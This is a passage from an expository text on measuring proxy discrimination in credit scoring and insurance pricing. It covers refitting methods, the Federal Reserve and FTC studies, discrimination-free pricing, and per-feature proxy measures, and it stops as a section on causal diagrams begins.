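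The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression. Credit models usually predict a yes-or-no outcome with logistic regression, whose weights describe changes in the odds. In these models, controlling for the group can change a feature's weight even when the feature is unrelated to the group. For example, suppose two groups are equally large and long credit histories are equally common in both. In one group, 50% of people with long histories and 20% of people with short ones repay. In the other, 80% and 50% do. A long history multiplies the odds of repayment by 4 within each group, but by only 3.45 in the whole population, where the repayment rates are 65% and 35%. Controlling for the group would therefore raise the weight even though there is no proxy effect. Comparing predicted probabilities avoids the problem, because the difference between long and short histories is 30 percentage points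 in each group and overall.

### Ways of refitting the model

The simplest way to refit the model is to add an indicator variable for each group. This gives each group its own baseline but keeps each feature's weight the same across groups. Another way is to fit the model on one group alone. Group membership doesn't vary there, so the feature cannot stand in for it, but the weights describe only that group and the sample is smaller.

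The two methods can disagree. Suppose the expected loss is 100 + 30X for group 0 and 120 + 50X for group 1, with the same mix of residents as before. The attribute-blind prices are 104 and 162, so postcode has a weight of 58. Refitting on group 0 gives a weight of 30, refitting on group 1 gives 50, and refitting with an indicator variable for the group gives 40. Subtracting each from 58 gives estimated proxy effects of 28, 8 and 18. An analyst who reports only one of these estimates should at least say which refit it came from.

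Both methods use the features already selected for the model. In the cancelling example, software that selects features by how well they predict would discard postcode, because its weight in the blind model is zero, and refitting the selected features would not bring it back. The analyst therefore also needs to repeat the whole model-building process, including feature selection, while controlling for the attribute.

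### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

In 2003 the US Congress ordered studies of whether credit scores disadvantage minorities and other groups. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the Federal Reserve Board refitted a scoring model both with indicator variables and on part of the population. The Board obtained 301,536 anonymous credit records from TransUnion, a credit bureau, as they stood in June 2003 and December 2004. It matched most of them to Social Security records, which contain age, sex and usually race. TransUnion also supplied 312 credit characteristics, such as the number of accounts on file and the months since the last missed payment.

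Commercial scoring models are trade secrets, so the Board's economists wrote an algorithm that imitated how the industry builds them. It predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on an account over the following 18 months. It had separate scorecards for people with at most two accounts, people with serious payment problems, and everyone else, whom the Board called "clean". The scores were percentile ranks from 0 to 100. Most of the analysis used the 232,467 people who also had two commercial scores. The Board's scores closely matched the commercial ones for each demographic group.

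The average score was 28.3 points lower for Black people than for non-Hispanic white people, but the economists found almost no measurable proxy effect. They refitted the model on white people alone, and again on everyone with indicators for race. Neither change moved the average score of any identified racial group by as much as 0.2 points, and only about 2% of individuals moved by 5 points or more. In follow-up work, economists at the Board repeated the whole model-building process, including the choice among the 312 characteristics, while controlling for race. This mostly replaced a few features with near-duplicates and again had little effect on the racial groups' scores. The results for sex were similar.

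The Federal Reserve Board attributed this mainly to a lack of correlation between race and the credit characteristics, none of which had a correlation above 0.1 with race in the finished model. That can only be part of the explanation, because a gap of 28 points between Black and white people implies a correlation of about 0.3 between race and the score, so the weak correlations must have added up. The refitting result does not depend on this explanation, since refitting measures γδ and not δ alone, but it does depend on the Board's model resembling the ones lenders used. The Board had fewer records than commercial developers and only three scorecards, so it could have missed proxy effects on small groups.

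### Two tests of the age of accounts

Age was the exception. The characteristic "average age of accounts on credit report" is closely related to a person's age, because a 25-year-old cannot have 20-year-old credit cards. On the clean scorecard, the most common range was 16 to 33 months for people under 30 and 110 to 152 months for people aged 62 or older. In the original model, the weight for the older group's range was 0.72 higher than for the younger group's, which multiplied the predicted odds of good repayment by about 2.1. In the follow-up work, the difference rose to about 0.97 in each of three refitted models that controlled for age, which multiplied the odds by about 2.6.

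The proxy effect was therefore negative, about 0.72 − 0.97 = −0.25. Account age distinguished good from bad payers better among people of the same age than across all ages, and leaving people's age out of the model weakened the effect of account age. Because short histories lower a score, the weaker effect benefited young people.

The Board also tried a more familiar test, which is to drop one feature, refit the model without it, and see whose scores change. The two tests gave opposite answers for this feature:

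| Change to the model | Average change, under 30 | Average change, recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the average age of accounts (clean scorecard only) | +5.4 points | +6.7 points |
| Refit with controls for age (all scorecards) | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |

Dropping the age of accounts narrowed the gap between the youngest and oldest people on the clean scorecard by about 7 points, or a quarter. This result alone doesn't show that lenders were using the feature as a proxy against the young, because dropping a feature removes its direct effect along with its proxy effect. Here the direct effect lowered young people's scores, and the proxy effect offset a small part of that. The proxy effect harmed people aged 62 or older, whose average score rose by 1.5 points when the economists controlled for age.

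The Federal Reserve Board concluded that dropping the feature would be "counterproductive" because the model already gave it too little weight. When the economists replaced only this feature's weights with those from a model that controlled for age, the advantage to young people and recent immigrants almost disappeared. About half of the disadvantage to older people remained, so other features must also have contributed to it.

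The drop-one-feature test measures how much a feature contributes to the group gap after the model is refitted without it. For the three insurers, dropping postcode leaves everyone paying 125 and reduces the gap to zero. The gap shrinks most in case I, where there is no proxy effect. The test can also make a feature look unimportant because other features contain much of the same information. For this reason, dropping any one of the Board's other characteristics typically changed a group's average score by a point or less.

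### The FTC's study of insurance scores

Under the same law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, studied the scores that car insurers calculate from customers' credit histories. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used five insurers' data on policies from 2000 and 2001, and added race and ethnicity from Social Security records, a list of Hispanic surnames and the census. The median score for African Americans was at the 23rd percentile of all customers, compared with the 54th for white customers.

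The economists first checked whether the scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group. The scores did, so they could not be acting only as a proxy. The economists then checked whether the groups differed in claims after controlling for other risk factors but not the score. If the groups did not differ, γ would be zero and the score would have nothing to stand in for. Finally, they added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to a model that already included the score, and recorded how much the score's effect changed.

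| Type of cover | Claims paid to African Americans relative to white customers | Risk of lowest tenth of scores relative to highest, no controls | The same, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to others' property | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injury to others | 1.48 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 1.43 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive (theft and other damage) | 1.63 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The results match the formula. For property damage, African American and white customers had almost the same claims, and the controls did not reduce the score's effect. For the other types of cover, African Americans had higher claims, and the controls did reduce the score's effect. The economists used bootstrapping to see how much of these changes could be due to chance, redrawing the sample at random 500 times and refitting both models each time.

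To express the proxy effect as a single number, the economists predicted each customer's claims without the score, with the score's ordinary weights, and with its weights from the model that controlled for race, ethnicity and income. They kept the other features' weights fixed and did not use the weights on race itself. Using scores raised African Americans' average predicted claims by 10.0% with the ordinary weights and by 8.9% with the controlled ones. For Hispanics, the increases were 4.2% and 3.5%. The proxy effects are the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points.

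Proxying accounted for about a ninth of the scores' effect for African Americans (1.1 of 10.0) and a sixth for Hispanics (0.7 of 4.2). An FTC press release described these effects as "1.1 percent and 0.7 percent", which could be misread as meaning that only about 1% of the scores' effect came from proxying. The shares also include anything the scores picked up from neighbourhood income, because the economists added the controls for race and income together.

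The FTC repeated the calculation for other rating variables. The table gives the increase in average predicted claims from using each one, first with its ordinary weights and then with the controlled weights.

| Variable | African Americans | Hispanics |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-based score | 10.0% → 8.9% | 4.2% → 3.5% |
| Geographic risk | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.3% → 2.2% |
| Years with the insurer | 0.4% → 0.1% | 2.4% → 1.9% |
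| Previous claims | 2.4% → 2.2% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

Credit scores had the largest proxy effect on African Americans in absolute terms, but not proportionally. About three-quarters of the small effect of years with the insurer disappeared, as did a third of the effect of geographic risk on Hispanics. A review of credit scores alone would have missed both of these proxy effects.

The economists also built their own scoring models from 180 credit variables. When they controlled for race, ethnicity and income, 13 of the 15 variables selected were the same as without the controls. When they used only white customers' data, eight of the 15 changed, but mostly to similar variables. Neither model narrowed the differences between African American and white customers' scores. Another model favoured variables that predicted claims well and race poorly. It reduced the share of African Americans in the lowest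 tenth of scores from 27% to 14%, but was much worse at predicting claims. As with the age of accounts, avoiding features that predict group membership changed the gap far more than removing the proxy effect did.

### Objections to the FTC's numbers

The commissioners voted four to one to publish the study. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that the agency had relied on data that insurers volunteered, although it could have compelled them to provide it. Some insurers had refused to let the agency see their records. Important risk variables were missing from the policy data, many customers had never had a score before the study, and the information on race was imprecise. Harbour concluded that the true proxy effect might be greater than the study found.

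The majority defended the data in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch, 2007). They pointed out that the five firms had 27% of the market and had given written assurances that their data were reliable. Insurers do not record race, so they could hardly have chosen records to produce a particular racial result. A separate set of claims data showed the same relationship between scores and risk. On the race data, the majority conceded that their methods were imprecise but knew of none more precise.

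Errors in the protected attribute make re-estimation understate the proxy effect, so that last reply does not answer the objection. Suppose the records in the two-postcode example give the wrong group for a random 10% of customers. In case III, controlling for the recorded group lowers the weight on postcode from 42 to only about 36, so the proxy effect seems to be 6 instead of 12. In case II, the weight falls from 30 to 14, so postcode appears to have a direct effect when it has none. Controlling for the recorded group removes only part of the true group's influence, and the weight on postcode still reflects the rest. An analyst who uses an imputed attribute faces the same problem, often with more errors.

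Consumer and civil-rights groups rejected the FTC's study on the day of its release. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007) called the data "handpicked" by the industry and said the study had found scoring to be a proxy for race. The FTC described the same result as "little effect as a 'proxy'". The two sides disagreed partly over the definition of a proxy, since the groups counted any proxy effect and the agency asked whether that effect was the main source of the scores' predictive power.

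The groups also complained that nobody had explained why credit history predicts car accidents. Better data from insurers would not necessarily answer this objection. The FTC found too little evidence to choose between the possible explanations. Re-estimation can show that low scores go with higher claims among African Americans as well as among white customers, but not what causes the claims. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that the scores were not principally a proxy for race but called the results "no cause for celebration" because the differences in scores between racial groups were so large.

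### Using the refitted weights to make predictions

The Federal Reserve and the FTC used re-estimation mainly to measure proxy effects. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove them from predictions. The analyst fits the model with the protected attribute included, keeps the weights on the other features, and then sets the attribute to its average for everyone when making predictions. The attribute helps to estimate the weights, but a person's own value of it does not affect their prediction. In the two-postcode example, this method produces the corrected prices.

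Pope and Sydnor present this as more accurate than banning contentious features. In case III, each customer's corrected price differs from their expected loss by 10, giving a mean squared error of 100. The attribute-blind prices have a lower mean squared error, 64, because they also reflect the link between postcode and group. Banning postcode means charging everyone 125, which raises the error to 505. Most of the accuracy in this example comes from the direct effect, which a ban would discard. In case II there is no direct effect to keep, so both approaches give a price of 125.

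### The input accountability test

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues ask instead whether a feature penalises members of a protected group who are as well qualified as everyone else. Their model is *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 US Supreme Court case about an employer that wanted strong prison guards. Rather than measure strength, the employer set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. The court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but it did not accept height and weight as a way to judge strength without evidence of how closely they were related to the strength the job needed.

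The input accountability test turns this reasoning into a procedure. The analyst first identifies the target, the quality that the decision-maker may legitimately look for, and checks that it can justify differences between groups. The next step is to split the feature into a part that the target explains and a remainder:

X = a + bT + e,

where T is the target, such as strength, and e is the part of height that strength does not explain. The feature passes if e has no statistically significant correlation with the protected attribute. Suppose men are on average 10 centimetres taller than women of equal strength. Strength then cannot account for all of the difference in height, the remainder is larger for men, and height fails. A strong woman would be at a disadvantage because of a difference that has nothing to do with the job.

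A feature can pass the test even if it produces a large gap between groups, provided the gap reflects the target. Bartlett and colleagues intend this because they want the test to implement the "business necessity" stage of a disparate-impact case, in which an employer may justify an unequal result. They reject the view that a feature is justified whenever it makes predictions more accurate, since a feature can predict the target and still penalise qualified people.

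The example of the three insurers shows that the test does not measure the proxy effect. Postcode passes in both case I and case II when the target is the expected loss, although its whole effect in case II is a proxy effect. In case I, the loss depends only on postcode, so it explains postcode completely and leaves no remainder. In case II, the loss depends only on the group, so the part of postcode that the loss does not explain is uncorrelated with the group. Using postcode in case II overcharges members of group 0 who live in postcode 1, whom the test was not designed to protect.

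Random variation in the target also makes the test less reliable. An insurer observes only actual losses, which depend on luck as well as on expected loss. Suppose luck adds as much variation to losses as differences in expected loss do. Actual losses then explain less of the variation in postcode, and the unexplained part has a correlation with the group of 0.42 in case I and 0.33 in case II. Postcode now fails the test in both cases, and by more in case I, where there is no proxying. Bartlett and colleagues list measurement error in the target among the main challenges for the test. They also discuss how to judge significance in very large data sets, where even a trivial correlation would be statistically significant.

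### Flexible models that reconstruct the attribute

Both federal studies examined models with about 10 to 15 features per scorecard and a fixed set of weights. Machine-learning models can also use features that reveal a person's group only in combination. A flexible model might therefore predict default better than a simple one partly because it combines features in a way that stands in for race.

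In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgages to distinguish "triangulation", in which a model infers the excluded attribute from other features, from "flexibility", in which it finds more complicated relationships between legitimate features and default. Re-estimating both a simple and a flexible model with race as an input can help separate the two. If the flexible model's advantage comes from triangulation, that advantage should shrink, because neither model needs to infer race any more.

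"Predictably Unequal?" reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from a switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, the switch also increased the differences in interest rates between and within groups, mostly because the model could fit more complex relationships, not because it could infer race from other variables. A more powerful model can thus widen the gap between groups without relying much more on proxies, and a lender could not prevent that simply by checking whether its model had reconstructed race.

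### Biased outcomes and missing causes

All of these methods treat the recorded outcome as correct. Suppose people in two postcodes commit offences at the same rate, but police patrol postcode 1 more heavily, so a model's training data contain 100 recorded offences per thousand residents in postcode 0 and 130 in postcode 1. If the figures are the same for both groups within each postcode, the weight on postcode is 30 before and after refitting, and the estimated proxy effect is zero. The estimate would still be zero if the police had chosen to patrol postcode 1 more heavily because of who lived there.

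Re-estimation corrects for one kind of bias in the records. If an insurer's files overstate group 1's losses by 20 in every postcode, the error becomes part of γ. The blind model attributes some of that error to postcode, and controlling for the group removes it from the postcode effect. The method fails when the error varies with the feature among people of the same group.

Bartlett and colleagues describe a health insurer's algorithm that used the cost of care to measure how ill patients were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than white patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Past spending probably predicts future spending within each racial group, and if so, it would keep its weight after refitting. It could also pass the input accountability test if the analyst accepted cost as the target. An analyst can detect the error only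 by comparing costs with a separate measure of illness.

A cause of the outcome that is missing from the data can distort the result in either direction. If residents of postcode 1 drive further because it has no railway station, and the insurer does not record mileage, refitting will attribute the extra claims to the postcode. The missing cause may also differ between groups. The FTC based its measure of geographic risk on accident claims, which captured car theft poorly, and African Americans and Hispanics are more often victims of car theft. In the model for comprehensive cover, race was probably standing in for local theft rates. The proxy effect was largest for this type of cover, and the FTC warned that the lack of a good theft measure might explain part of the effect. Imprecise race data would make the study's estimate of the proxy effect too small, while the missing theft data could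 make it too large.

Controlling for age could not correct the credit scores of recent immigrants in the Federal Reserve's study. Their American credit records began only when they arrived, so the records resembled those of much younger people, but the immigrants repaid like others their own age. Their scores were therefore too low, even though the proxy effect raised them by 0.7 points. The Federal Reserve Board suggested adding credit histories from their home countries to the model.

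## Splitting a prediction into a direct part and a proxy part

Re-estimation gives a proxy effect for each weight in a model. But a neural network has no single weight for postcode, and its reliance on postcode as a proxy can differ between customers. Actuaries have developed a method that uses a model's predictions instead of its weights, so it works with many kinds of model. It can measure the proxy effect of each feature for each person.

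### The corrected price

The method starts from the full-information prediction,

μ(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a],

which is the expected loss of customers who have features x and belong to group a. An insurer that charged this price would be using the protected attribute openly. In this notation, the attribute-blind prediction is

μ(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) × P(A = a | X = x).

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, replace each group's share of the people with those features by its share of the whole portfolio:

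μ*(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) × P(A = a).

The weights no longer depend on x, so a feature cannot change the price by revealing the group. Any fixed weights would achieve this, but the overall shares are the usual choice and have a causal justification under some assumptions. Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs, but they add a definition that works with any model and address the total the insurer collects.

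In case III of the two-postcode example, the expected loss is 100 + 30X + 20A and the groups are equally large.

| Price in case III | Postcode 0 | Postcode 1 | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information, group 0 | 100 | 130 | |
| Full-information, group 1 | 120 | 150 | |
| Attribute-blind | 104 | 146 | 25.2 |
| Corrected | 110 | 140 | 18 |
| Blind minus corrected | −6 | +6 | 7.2 |

The last row gives the proxy part of each customer's price. Residents of postcode 1 pay 6 too much and residents of postcode 0 pay 6 too little, whichever group they belong to. The difference of 12 is the proxy effect of postcode.

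Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented health insurer. Women make up 85% of its smokers but only 30% of its non-smokers, and they claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. If the insurer ignored gender, it would expect 0.229 claims a year from a smoker and 0.176 from a non-smoker. The formula corrects these figures to 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from smokers being mostly women.

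They also simulated 100,000 health policies in which 80% of smokers were women and smoking had no effect on the costs of childbirth. A neural network trained without gender still predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers. The predictions of a network trained with gender did not depend on smoking for those costs, so neither did the corrected price.

### Why a gap between the groups remains

The correction reduces the group gap in case III from 25.2 to 18. A gap remains because more members of group 1 live in postcode 1, where losses are 30 higher for everyone, and the corrected price still reflects that difference. Lindholm and colleagues intend this, because they want to stop features from standing in for the group while keeping whatever the features predict independently of group membership.

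Critics who want equal average prices, a standard called demographic parity, can object that members of group 1 still pay 18 more on average. If past discrimination put them in the riskier postcode, they pay more because of it even under the corrected price. Lindholm and colleagues accept that their adjustment is not meant to correct historical or current injustices. In their 2026 paper, they also acknowledge that demographic parity is easy to explain and politically salient, and they cite a Citizens Advice report on an "ethnicity penalty" in insurance.

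Equalizing average prices has drawbacks, however. The insurer could close the gap by charging everyone 125, but people in the safer postcode would then pay for the other postcode's higher risk. It could instead set prices by group. One standard method, similar to Adler and colleagues' treatment of incomes, gives each customer an average of the prices at their rank in every group. Two people with identical features may then pay different prices because of their group, which Lindholm and colleagues count as direct discrimination.

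The gap also depends on who buys from each insurer, so two insurers might have to adjust the price of the same risk differently. In a 2024 preprint, Lindholm and colleagues suggest requiring equality across the whole market instead, which would still allow gaps within one company's portfolio.

The dispute matters most when the correction widens the gap. In the cancelling example, where the expected loss is 100 + 30X − 50A, the blind price is 90 in both postcodes and the gap is zero. The corrected prices are 75 and 105, so the safer group, group 1, pays 18 more on average than group 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to remove proxy effects or to equalise average prices. Lindholm and colleagues found a similar conflict in an example where the blind and full-information prices are the same. That price involves no proxy discrimination but fails all three of the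 most popular tests of fairness between groups, a result they called "puzzling".

### Collecting enough to cover the losses

Corrected prices do not always add up to the insurer's expected losses. They do in case III, because the effects of postcode and group are additive. In the smoking example, the corrected prices cover 110.77 of the 112 claims. The gap between women's and men's claim rates is larger among smokers than among non-smokers, and pricing smokers as if they had the portfolio's average mix of women and men misses some of the resulting claims.

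Lindholm and colleagues offer several ways to make up the shortfall, which was only about 0.2% in the simulated portfolio. The insurer can add the same amount to every price, although this can make some prices negative, or scale all prices up by about 1%. It can also change the weights in the formula, counting women as 48.3% of customers instead of 44.8%. But as Lindholm and colleagues concede in the preprint, each of these repairs makes prices depend slightly on how features and groups are associated in the portfolio, which the correction was meant to prevent.

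*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes instead adjusting the probabilities behind the price until the price is no longer sensitive to the protected attribute. In its example, the premium for the riskiest customers rose above the riskier group's expected loss. A corrected price cannot exceed that loss, because it is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses.

### Distance from an admissible price

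Comparing blind and corrected prices works when the analyst knows that the insurer charges the expected loss. An auditor may have only a list of prices from an unknown model. For this situation, Lindholm and colleagues define a set of admissible prices, which they regard as free of proxy discrimination, and measure how far the actual prices are from the nearest one. A price π(x) is admissible if

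π(x) = c + Σₐ vₐ μ(x, a),

where c and the weights vₐ are the same for every customer, each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. The corrected price fits this description, with c = 0 and vₐ = P(A = a). So does a flat price, which ignores features altogether and therefore cannot use them as proxies. Blends of the two are also admissible.

The measure is

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σₐ vₐ μ(X, a))²] / Var(π(X)),

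where the minimum is over all permitted values of c and vₐ. To calculate it, the analyst predicts each customer's loss as if they belonged to each group in turn, and then regresses the actual prices on those predictions, subject to the limits on the weights. PD is the share of the variation in prices that the regression leaves unexplained. It runs from 0 to 1.

In case III, the predicted loss rises by 30 between the postcodes for either group, so an admissible price can rise by at most 30. The blind price rises by 42, which is 12 more than that limit. The nearest admissible prices are 110 and 140, which match the corrected prices, and PD is (12/42)² = 0.08. The table adds two invented insurers to test the measure further.

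| Insurer | Price difference between postcodes | Proxy effect | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I: loss 100 + 50X | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Case II: loss 100 + 50A | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Case III: loss 100 + 30X + 20A | 42 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Safer group in the riskier postcode: loss 100 + 30X − 20A | 18 | −12 | 0 |
| Case I with 10% added to every price | 55 | 0 | 0.008 |

PD ranks the original three insurers correctly, unlike the measures of influence, but it gives the wrong answer for the last two. When the safer group lives in the riskier postcode, the proxy effect shrinks the price difference from 30 to 18. A blend of the corrected price and a flat price produces the same difference, so PD is zero. The same thing happens in an example in Lindholm and colleagues, who note that for attribute-blind prices an analyst could require c = 0 and weights that add up to exactly 1. Under that stricter rule, PD for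 this insurer would be (12/18)² = 0.44.

The last insurer adds a 10% profit margin to prices that involve no proxying, and PD rises above zero because the weights would have to add up to 1.1, which exceeds the limit. In the example where the expected loss is ½ + X + A, the blind price of ½ + 2X has a PD of ¼. An insurer that charged 3X would collect the same average but penalise high values of X even more, without predicting losses any better. The limit on the weights is there to give such prices a higher PD, in this case 4/9, but it also raises PD for ordinary profit margins. The preprint calls the penalty on profit margins excessive and suggests that insurers disclose the predicted loss and the commercial adjustment separately, so that an auditor can apply PD to the prediction alone.

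### Which features are responsible

The difference between a customer's price and the nearest admissible price, written Λ(x), serves as a measure of proxying for that person. In case III it is −6 or +6. To trace it to features, Lindholm and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in Λ each feature explains. The first-order measure for feature i is

PDᵢ = Var(E[Λ | Xᵢ]) / Var(π(X)),

which covers what the feature explains on its own. A second measure, total sensitivity, is the part of the variation that the other features together cannot explain. Neither usually adds up to PD across the features, so they also calculate Shapley values, which do, crediting each feature with the extra variation in Λ that it explains.

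They applied the measures to a motor insurer's data from around the turn of the century, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 policy-years. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance, but did not use it to set prices. The paper anonymizes the five ethnic groups. Group 1 had about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 for the others.

Differences between the groups' average prices accounted for 8.9% of the variation in full-information prices, 6.4% in blind prices and 5.3% in corrected prices. The correction therefore reduced the blind prices' share by only about a sixth. PD for the blind prices was 0.00277. PD uses squared differences, so its square root is easier to interpret. The square root shows that the standard deviation of the proxy part was about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. Lindholm and colleagues describe proxying as a relatively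 small part of the overall variation, but judge it substantial compared with the effect of deliberately distorting the model.

An average over the portfolio also doesn't show which customers are most affected. Proxying was strongest for drivers in group 1 aged about 20. The feature with the largest first-order contribution was "covariate 17", whose real name the insurer kept confidential. Its third level applied to 17.1% of group 1 but to less than 2% of every other group. Given the group sizes, this suggests that about two-thirds of the customers at that level belonged to group 1, which made up only 9% of the portfolio. For some of them, the proxy part of the price reached 0.06 expected claims a year, compared with an average of about 0.25 claims per customer.

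The Shapley values also ranked covariate 17 first, but they were negative for two other features. Approximation error is a more likely reason than the one Lindholm and colleagues suggest, which is that these features reduce proxy discrimination. Exact Shapley values of this kind cannot be negative, because learning one more feature can never reduce the share of variation explained. The software estimated the values from a second neural network, so small values may partly reflect estimation error.

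### Two roles for one feature

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split the effect of a feature more directly. A postcode enters the blind price twice, once in the expected loss μ(x, a) and once in the probability of belonging to each group. They let the two occurrences take different values:

ν(x, x′) = Σₐ μ(x, a) × P(A = a | X = x′).

The first argument sets the risk, and the second is used only to infer the group. When both are the same, ν is the ordinary blind price. For case III, its four values are:

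| | Group inferred from postcode 0 | Group inferred from postcode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of postcode 0 | 104 | 116 |
| Risk of postcode 1 | 134 | 146 |

The price changes by 30 down a column, which is the direct effect, and by 12 along a row, which is the proxy effect. Averaging each row over the whole population gives the corrected prices, 110 and 140.

For a numerical feature such as age, the direct effect is the slope of ν in its first argument and the proxy effect is the slope in its second, both measured at the customer's actual features. They add up to the slope of the blind price. If A is 0 or 1 and h(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x), then

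proxy effect of Xᵢ = ∂h(x)/∂xᵢ × (μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)).

The first factor is how fast the probability of belonging to group 1 changes with the feature, and the second is how much the group matters to the loss of someone with those features. In case III, their product is 0.6 × 20 = 12. This matches the result from the omitted-variable formula, but here both factors can vary from person to person.

The analyst needs a model of losses that includes the protected attribute and a classifier that predicts the attribute from the features. Once both are fitted, the analyst can examine another feature or customer without refitting either. The split also keeps the sign of the effect, so a feature that reduces a price difference gets a negative value, where PD might be zero.

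### Age as a proxy for gender in motor insurance

Abootalebi and colleagues first tested the method on a public data set of about 100,000 motor policies, with gender as the protected attribute and age as the feature of interest. Women held 37% of the policies. Their expected claims for damage to other people's property were about 33% lower than those of men with the same recorded characteristics. The classifier predicted gender from age alone, because no other feature clearly predicted it. Older customers were slightly less likely to be women, with each year of age lowering the log-odds by 0.0104.

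Age therefore had a positive proxy effect, since older customers were more likely to be men and this raised their blind price slightly. At the average share of women, one more year of age lowers the probability of being a woman by about 0.24 percentage points. The formula multiplies this drop by the 33% difference in claims, which raises the price by about 0.09%, or just under 1% per decade. The direct effect of age was much larger across most of the portfolio, and each customer's blind and corrected prices were nearly the same.

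To check that the method would detect stronger proxying, Abootalebi and colleagues redrew each customer's gender at random so that it depended on age about ten times as strongly. The proxy effects grew about tenfold, although the direct effect still dominated overall.

They also looked for individual customers who might need attention. A large ratio of proxy effect to direct effect means little if age hardly changes the customer's price. They therefore suggest flagging customers only if one year of age changes the price by more than 1% and the proxy effect is more than 20% of the direct effect. In the original data, high ratios occurred mostly among customers whose price barely changed with age. In the altered data, some customers exceeded both thresholds. The thresholds are rules of thumb for screening, and no regulator has set them.

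### Features without a slope

Most insurance features are categories, such as occupation or type of car, so a price has no slope with respect to them. Abootalebi and colleagues therefore use multiple correspondence analysis to convert the categories into numerical coordinates, and keep every coordinate so that no information is lost. They then change one category in a customer's record, draw a straight line from the old coordinates to the new ones, and separately add up the direct and proxy slopes along it. The two totals, called Aumann–Shapley attributions, sum to the change in price.

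The line matters when the size of one effect depends on the other. In the earlier example, the expected loss is 100 + 30X in group 0 and 120 + 50X in group 1, and the blind price rises by 58. If the analyst changes the risk first and the inferred group second, the direct effect is 34 and the proxy effect is 24. In the opposite order, they are 46 and 12. Moving along the line changes the risk and the inferred group together and gives 40 and 18. Averaging the two orders gives the same answer here, but it doesn't need coordinates and avoids pricing imaginary customers partway between two categories.

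The second data set had 172,559 policies and eleven categorical features. The insurer did not disclose the line of business or the meaning of any feature except gender. Women's expected claim frequency was 7.7% higher than men's, with other features held fixed. The classifier predicted gender weakly, with an AUC of 0.62.

For 1,000 customers, Abootalebi and colleagues changed one feature at a time to each of its other categories. The median direct effect, ignoring its sign, was 9.6% of the average predicted frequency. The median proxy effect was 0.24%, and 95% of the proxy effects were below 1.11%.

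The feature that best predicted claims, X4, also best predicted gender. One of its categories, E, lowered the expected number of claims by about 59% compared with the reference category, but it also raised the odds of being a woman by a factor of about 2.5. For a customer who would otherwise be equally likely to be a man or a woman, that raises the probability of being a woman from 50% to 71%. This proxy effect adds about 1.6% to the prediction, which offsets a small part of the 59% reduction.

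Abootalebi and colleagues conclude that the proxy effects of gender were weak but systematic in both portfolios, and that the insurers did not need to make costly changes to their pricing. They warn against generalising from this. Gender was hard to predict from the features in both portfolios, while the motor data on ethnicity showed much stronger effects for one group.

### What the split requires

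All of these calculations need the protected attribute for at least some customers, even though the final price does not use it. Customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive, or answer them untruthfully, and Lindholm and colleagues note that collecting such data could face legal challenge. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) trains one neural network to predict both the loss and the attribute, which works when the attribute is known for only some policies. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with insurers that receive the attribute only in a form altered to protect privacy.

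The calculations also need a reliable model of μ(x, a), and accurate blind prices are not evidence that the model is reliable. Suppose an analyst in case III fits the model 102 + 36X + 10A, perhaps because the software shrinks the weight on the group. The model's predictions average 104 and 146 over the residents of the two postcodes, which are the correct blind prices. But the proxy effect calculated from it is 0.6 × 10 = 6, half the true value. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that PD depends heavily on the type of model chosen. They suggest calculating it with several plausible models and looking for the admissible price whose worst error across those models is smallest.

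Comparing predicted and actual losses for each group within each postcode would expose the faulty model. Its largest errors, of 8 each, are for members of group 1 in postcode 0 and group 0 in postcode 1. Each of these combinations contains only a tenth of the customers, so the analyst has the least data where the errors are largest.

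## Using causal diagrams to decide which influence is objectionable

In case III, the insurer's prices differ by 42 between the postcodes, and 12 of that is a proxy effect. These numbers are the same whatever the reason postcode and group are correlated. Landlords might turn away members of one group, people might adopt their neighbours' religion, or families might hand down both a home and a faith. Someone who objects to the first might accept the last, but the records are compatible with all three. A causal diagram lets an analyst state which explanation they assume and work out what follows from it.

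### Three diagrams for the same data

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following the arrows. Each variable also has an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and some random variation.

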